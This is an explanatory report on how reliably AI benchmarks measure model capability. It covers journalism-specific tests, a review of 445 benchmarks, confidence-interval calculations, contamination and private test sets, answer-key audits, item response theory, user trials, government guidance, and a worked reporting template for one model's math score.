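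Some journalists now test models on tasks they know well. After OpenAI advertised GPT-5 as better at visual reasoning, staff at Columbia University's Tow Center found it slightly better at identifying where, when and by whom a photo was taken. But Bellingcat, an investigative group, found it much worse than an older OpenAI model at working out a photo's location. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) reports both results, along with the BBC's finding that AI tools often distorted the content of news articles. A newsroom that relied on OpenAI's claim might have switched to a model that was worse for its purpose.

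A shared benchmark for journalism would save newsrooms from repeating this work, but is hard to build. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where 23 journalism professionals discussed tasks such as summarizing documents and checking facts. The participants disagreed about what makes a good result. Length and engagement might matter most in a summary meant for readers, while a reporter using a summary for research would care more about bias and sources.

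They also faced the usual choice between public questions and private ones. The private ones would come from newsrooms' own files, which reflect the work journalists care about. Some participants wanted a standard benchmark to help them decide whether to adopt a new model, but many others preferred instructions for building their own tests.

Li and colleagues made a prototype "cookbook" with three examples, each based on a published investigation and its data. One uses a Washington Post investigation that found 1,500 reports of unwanted sexual behavior on six apps. Each example explains the data and scoring and lets a journalist change the prompt or the models. The published findings may be in the models' training data, so a newsroom would get a better test by using its own data.

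*NewsBench* (2026) tests how well chatbots report news to the public. It evaluated four models' answers to 3,135 prompts for neutrality, factual accuracy and quality of sources. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model in the top two on all three. The model with the best score for sources, 81.5, gave answers free of false claims only 58.9% of the time. As with Harvey's legal tasks, a longer answer has more chances to fail.

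The accuracy scores may also be less reliable than those for neutrality and source quality. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which appears to describe the method behind *NewsBench*, presents validation results for those two but describes factual accuracy as at an earlier stage. It reports that its experts include journalists, lawyers and intelligence analysts.

### Rewriting a headline

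Quartz's headline on GPT-5 was "OpenAI launches GPT-5 with 'PhD-level' intelligence and aggressive pricing". An editor could have corrected it on launch day with a few questions:

| Question | Answer | Change to the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Who says the model is "PhD-level"? | Altman, whose company sells it | Attribute the phrase to him |
| What was he describing? | How it feels to talk to the model | Remove "intelligence" |
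| Which model had OpenAI compared with PhD holders in 2024? | o1, on questions in three sciences | Remove "PhD-level" |
| What did OpenAI compare GPT-5 with on work tasks? | Other OpenAI models | Name the comparison group |
| Who ran that comparison? | OpenAI | Add "in company tests" |

The revised headline, "OpenAI undercuts rivals with GPT-5, which beat its other models in company tests", is four words longer than the original. Readers still learn that the model is cheap and that OpenAI measured an improvement.

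## Methods for measuring and reporting capability more reliably

An editor can correct a headline only if the people who produced the score have explained how they got it. Benchmark papers often leave this out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest review of the problem, examined 445 benchmarks for language models.

The researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and searched the titles and abstracts for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189. They used GPT-4o mini to rule out most of those. Twenty-nine experts read the other 522, kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and recorded how each was built.

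| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Uses a widely agreed definition | about 41% |
| Takes at least some tasks from whatever data was easy to get | 39.3% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Gives evidence that it measures the ability | 53.4% |

About 59% of the benchmarks in the review had no definition or a contested one, as with "harmlessness". The review's press release, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), gives the share as "around half".

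Easily available data, which statisticians call a convenience sample, can bias a test in ways its builders don't notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on that exam wouldn't predict how the model handles larger numbers.

These percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most quoted. It counts what papers report, so a benchmark whose paper omits error bars may still be good.

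The researchers make eight recommendations to benchmark builders:

- define the ability, including what the test leaves out
- measure only that ability, so that a strict answer format, for example, doesn't cost a model points
- choose tasks that represent the whole range
- explain the limits of any reused data
- prepare for contamination, for example by holding some items back
- use statistics to compare models
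- analyze the models' errors
- justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability

Bean and colleagues try the list on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark, and judge it generally valid for what it covers. GSM8K's makers described the task clearly, wrote new questions and compared models over several runs, but they held no questions back and did not analyze errors. Bean and colleagues would also have let models answer with an expression for the grader to calculate, so that a multiplication error wouldn't count as a failure of reasoning.

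A checklist can't remove the reasons people skip these steps. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of benchmark flaws and attributes many of the flaws to commercial and competitive pressure, which rewards record scores more than careful measurement.

### Error bars

The basic calculation of uncertainty takes one line. If a model gets a share p of n items right, the standard error of its score is

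√(p(1 − p)/n).

The best score on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 was 80.9% on 500 tasks. Its standard error is √(0.809 × 0.191 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.4 points, in each direction, from about 77% to 84%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many tasks.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger set of possible items. Such an interval estimates the model's score on that larger set. The formula works badly for scores near 100% on a small test, so statisticians use other methods for those scores. For GPT-6 Astra's 40 correct answers out of 41 on FrontierMath Tier 4, the formula gives an interval that ends at 102%.

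Comparing two models on the same items needs a different calculation. Suppose model A solves 405 of 500 tasks (81%) and model B solves 385 (77%). If the two scores were unrelated, the interval for A's lead would run from −1 to 9 points, and the lead could be chance. But models tend to find the same tasks hard. If a is the number of tasks that only A solved and b is the number that only B solved, the standard error of A's lead is

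√(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n.

With a = 40 and b = 20, this is about 1.5 points. The interval now runs from 1 to 7, so A is probably better. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because nobody has to run the models again. The calculation does require each model's result on every item, but announcements usually give only totals.

Items that come in groups have the opposite effect. MGSM, another arithmetic benchmark, has 250 problems in ten languages each. A model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in Thai, so the 2,500 items carry less information than 2,500 separate problems would. If each group has m items and the scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

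√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Miller measured a factor of 1.88 for MGSM, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, so its 2,500 items give only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the factor was 3.05. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified's tasks come from Django, so the 3.4-point interval is probably too narrow for estimating how the model would do on other Python projects.

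Evaluators can reduce the random noise in a model's score by asking each question several times and averaging the results. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question four times halves the variance of the score and narrows the confidence interval by about 30%, but makes the test four times as expensive to run. Even unlimited repetition would remove only two-thirds of the variance in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

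Published error bars are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Suitable methods already exist. *evalci* (2026) presents software that handles paired and grouped items, and describes every routine in it as decades old.

The right interval also depends on which accuracy is being estimated. A February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the broader set of similar questions. The first can be estimated more precisely because the only uncertainty is whether the model would answer the same way again. A statistically significant difference between two models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond may therefore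 not be enough evidence that they differ on graduate-level science questions in general.

NIST also tested a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. It usually gives narrower intervals but relies on more assumptions. NIST applied it to 22 language models and found differences that average scores don't show. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. On the table questions, the models tended to get the same ones right or wrong on every try. On the fallacy questions, their answers to the same question varied more, so a second try would be more likely to change the result.

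Error bars account only for random variation, so the 3.4 points for SWE-bench Verified don't include the effect of its faulty tasks, which may make up 16% of the benchmark. Error bars are becoming more common. Miller credits Chatbot Arena with popularizing confidence intervals and notes that Meta published some for its Llama 3 models, but the 16% figure in Bean and colleagues' review shows that many researchers still leave them out.

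### Private and renewed test sets

Statistics can't correct for answers that a model has memorized. Keeping the questions private helps, but readers then have to trust the benchmark's builders. That was harder with FrontierMath, because it had uncorrected errors and OpenAI had access to the solutions. Private questions also become less secret as they are used, because testing a model that runs on its developer's computers means sending the questions there.

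A government agency could hold the questions instead. NIST has started a voluntary program that tests models in a closed environment on data their developers haven't seen. Its first three tasks focus on image analysis.

Other benchmark builders keep replacing their questions. LiveBench takes new questions from recent sources, and LiveCodeBench records the date of each coding problem so evaluators can choose problems newer than a model's training data. But a new edition may be easier or harder than the last, which makes it difficult to tell whether models have improved. Good questions, like GPQA's, are also expensive to write.

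New benchmarks don't stay useful for long. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that rated 29 as highly saturated. The share was only somewhat higher among benchmarks more than five years old (54.5%) than among those less than two years old (42.9%).

### Audits and audit trails

Someone still has to check the answer key, whether the questions are public or private. Ganhotra, who complained that OpenAI kept its verdicts on individual SWE-bench tasks private, proposes a rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany every score and include:

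- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- any details that the tests require but the instructions don't mention
- what the builders did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around the model. The director would learn from the trail that the model may have trained on some of the answers and that the tests reject some correct ones. Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks, where it would be hardest to enforce. Cursor, for example, advertised its Composer 2.5 model with scores on its own CursorBench, which outsiders can't check.

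The rule is still a proposal, and it would take a lot of work to follow, since audits like OpenAI's need several engineers for each task. Other methods reduce the work by looking for suspicious questions first. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) use the pattern of models' answers to choose which questions experts should review. For instance, if strong models miss a question that weak ones get right, its answer key may be wrong.

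A December 2026 study used a similar idea on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 questions. The models disputed the answer key on 69 of them. The key was wrong on 63 of those, about 1.2% of all the questions tested, and the answer the models shared was correct in 61 cases. The true share of wrong keys may be higher, because models that have learned the same mistake as the key would not dispute it.

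### Estimating abilities from many benchmarks

Other researchers accept that every benchmark has flaws and try to combine the results. Most of them borrow from item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. This is the formula behind Arena's ratings on a different scale, with a question in place of the opponent. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one that is a point higher has a 73% chance.

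Evaluators can test models with fewer questions if they know how difficult each question is. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* cites a study that cut six benchmarks, with 28,632 items in total, to less than 3% of their original size. It also describes how Epoch AI uses a similar method to put around 40 benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A single scale can't show whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named for. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tries to separate several abilities. Larger models do better at almost everything, so earlier methods that look for hidden factors behind benchmark scores mostly find the models' size. Methods that predict performance from size treat scores as exact, so they mistake noise for ability.

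In Kearns's "structured capabilities model", an AI model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities influence its scores, with an allowance for measurement error. Kearns tested the method on results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, where it explained the scores better than the methods based on hidden factors alone and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the methods based on size. But using it requires knowing each AI model's size, which the leading companies rarely publish.

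Kearns argues that many measurements of the same ability can give a good estimate even if each benchmark has problems, because the errors average out. That works only if the errors are unrelated. If every mathematics benchmark has leaked into the training data, all the scores will be too high, and averaging them won't correct that.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks share some flaws. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order. But in one analysis, two benchmarks that both used a language model as the judge were more likely to agree than two that were supposed to test the same ability.

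A score on BBQ, a test of social bias, may not reflect how biased a model is. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons poorly. A biased model could also pass by recognizing the trick.

Model rankings on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias score for a new model, so a company that improves its model's reasoning could get a higher BBQ score and appear to have reduced bias.

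Ai2's *BenchMIRT* reached the same conclusion with a different method. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, used a program to analyze more than 34,000 questions and 100 models without labeling the benchmarks by purpose. The program found two main abilities, safety and general reasoning, and BBQ was much more closely related to reasoning than to safety.

This evidence is limited because Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which raises scores on many benchmarks at once and may account for some of BBQ's correlation with reasoning. Good bias tests could also disagree with one another if bias is several different things. A textbook from Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that statistics alone can't establish what a benchmark measures, because that also takes knowledge of the subject.

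Computing time is a smaller obstacle than it was. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on high-end processors, but they published their data, so the builder of a new benchmark can run some of the same models on it and compare the results. Combined indexes like Epoch's are already in regular use. Kearns's model and the tests for mislabeled benchmarks are still research methods.

### When rankings are more reliable than scores

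Moritz Hardt, whose book on benchmarks Quanta Magazine covered in October 2026, argues that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are wrong. For example, FrontierMath's faulty problems lowered every model's score but left the ranking much the same.

Comparing models on a flawed benchmark works when the flaw affects them all about equally. Contamination often doesn't, since one developer may have trained on the answers when another hasn't. Strict tests also affect models unequally, since loosening those in SWE-bench Verified would reorder nearly all the leading systems. Even a flaw that affects all models equally makes close rankings less certain, because it shrinks the gap between the models. With 42% of FrontierMath's problems faulty, a ten-point gap on the sound problems would shrink to about six points on the full benchmark.

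Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning mostly ranked models in a similar order. Benchmarks of bias or of refusing harmful requests often disagreed with others of the same kind, and some pairs ranked models in nearly opposite orders. These results suggest that a company can rely on rankings more when it wants a generally capable model than when it wants the safest one.

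A hospital also can't learn from a ranking whether the best model is good enough. To find that out, it needs evidence about what happens when people use the model.

### Trials with real users

The most direct evidence comes from randomly assigning people to work with or without AI, as in the Oxford trial. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) calls such experiments "human uplift studies" when they measure whether AI helps people do a task better than they could with, say, an internet search. NAAIMES is an AI evaluation network of nine countries and the European Union.

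Trials like these need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent answers. In the Oxford trial, 43% of participants' answers chose the right course of action. Detecting an improvement to 48% would take about 1,550 answers per group, and the trial had 600. It could easily have missed a benefit of that size, or a harm.

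Trials are also slow. By the time the Oxford results appeared, companies had replaced all three models. Large trials are normal for medical products such as the Swedish breast screening software, but still rare for chatbots.

Evaluators can make ordinary benchmarks a little more realistic, without running a trial, by testing models through the chatbot apps that most people use. They usually send questions through an API, a connection meant for software, but an app may add its own instructions and tools. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that API scores are an unreliable guide to how a model performs in a chatbot app.

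### Independent evaluators

A company that tests its own model chooses the settings and decides which results to publish. Independent evaluators such as Epoch AI, METR and Artificial Analysis have less reason to inflate a model's scores, but they rarely see its training data, and not every developer gives them the answer probabilities that Miller's most precise method for multiple-choice tests requires.

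NAAIMES warns that a test can seriously underestimate a model if the evaluators don't find prompts and tools that suit it. Finding them costs money, and NAAIMES notes that independent evaluators often have little. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the industry has a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to create meaningful benchmarks for the most advanced models.

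Evaluators also vary in how independent they are. Epoch built FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, and Arena sells services to the companies it ranks. Readers need to know who paid for a test as well as who ran it.

### Official guidance

Governments began to publish detailed advice on benchmarks in 2026. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. NAAIMES still linked to the draft when it issued its own guidance in July.

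The NAAIMES document advises independent evaluators to decide what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark, read some of the questions, compare automatic grades with human judgments on a sample, and record every change they make to the prompts or the scoring. Several of its points repeat Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word, so official advice already includes that part of the research.

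The guidance covers only existing automated tests, not agent tests or trials with users. It also explicitly excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still publish a score that a reporter describes as "PhD-level".

NIST published another draft in August for organizations that want to design their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that puts an AI system through a series of events chosen to suit the organization's goals. This could help a law firm or hospital whose work no public benchmark covers, but organizations that each design their own tests won't be able to compare scores.

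NAAIMES notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to show that their results are sound, apply outside the test and can be reproduced. Companies choose whether to sign the code, and these requirements are in its safety and security chapter, so they don't cover every score in a product announcement.

### A reporting template

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives policymakers three questions to ask about any result: what someone is claiming, what the test measured, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, which companies and others often use to support inflated claims about reasoning.

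The table below applies those questions and the methods above to GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4. No official body requires such a table.

| What to report | GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|
| Score | 97.6% (40 of 41 private problems) |
| 95% confidence interval | About 87% to just under 100% |
| Task | Write a program that returns the final answer to a research-level problem |
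| Setting | The best result at any effort setting |
| Known faults | Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026 |
| Possible exposure | OpenAI has most of FrontierMath's solutions |
| Funding | OpenAI, which also made the model |
| Human baseline | None for the corrected version |
| Nearest competitor | Claude Fable 5, with 36 of 41; chance could explain the difference |
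| Claim the score supports | The model can solve most problems of this kind when they have a checkable answer |
| Claim it doesn't support | The model can solve most open problems (it solved 2 of 68 on FrontierMath Erdős) |

Most news stories have no room for eleven rows, but a reporter could fit the essentials into one sentence: "GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41 research-level math problems with checkable answers, on a test that OpenAI, the model's maker, paid for."
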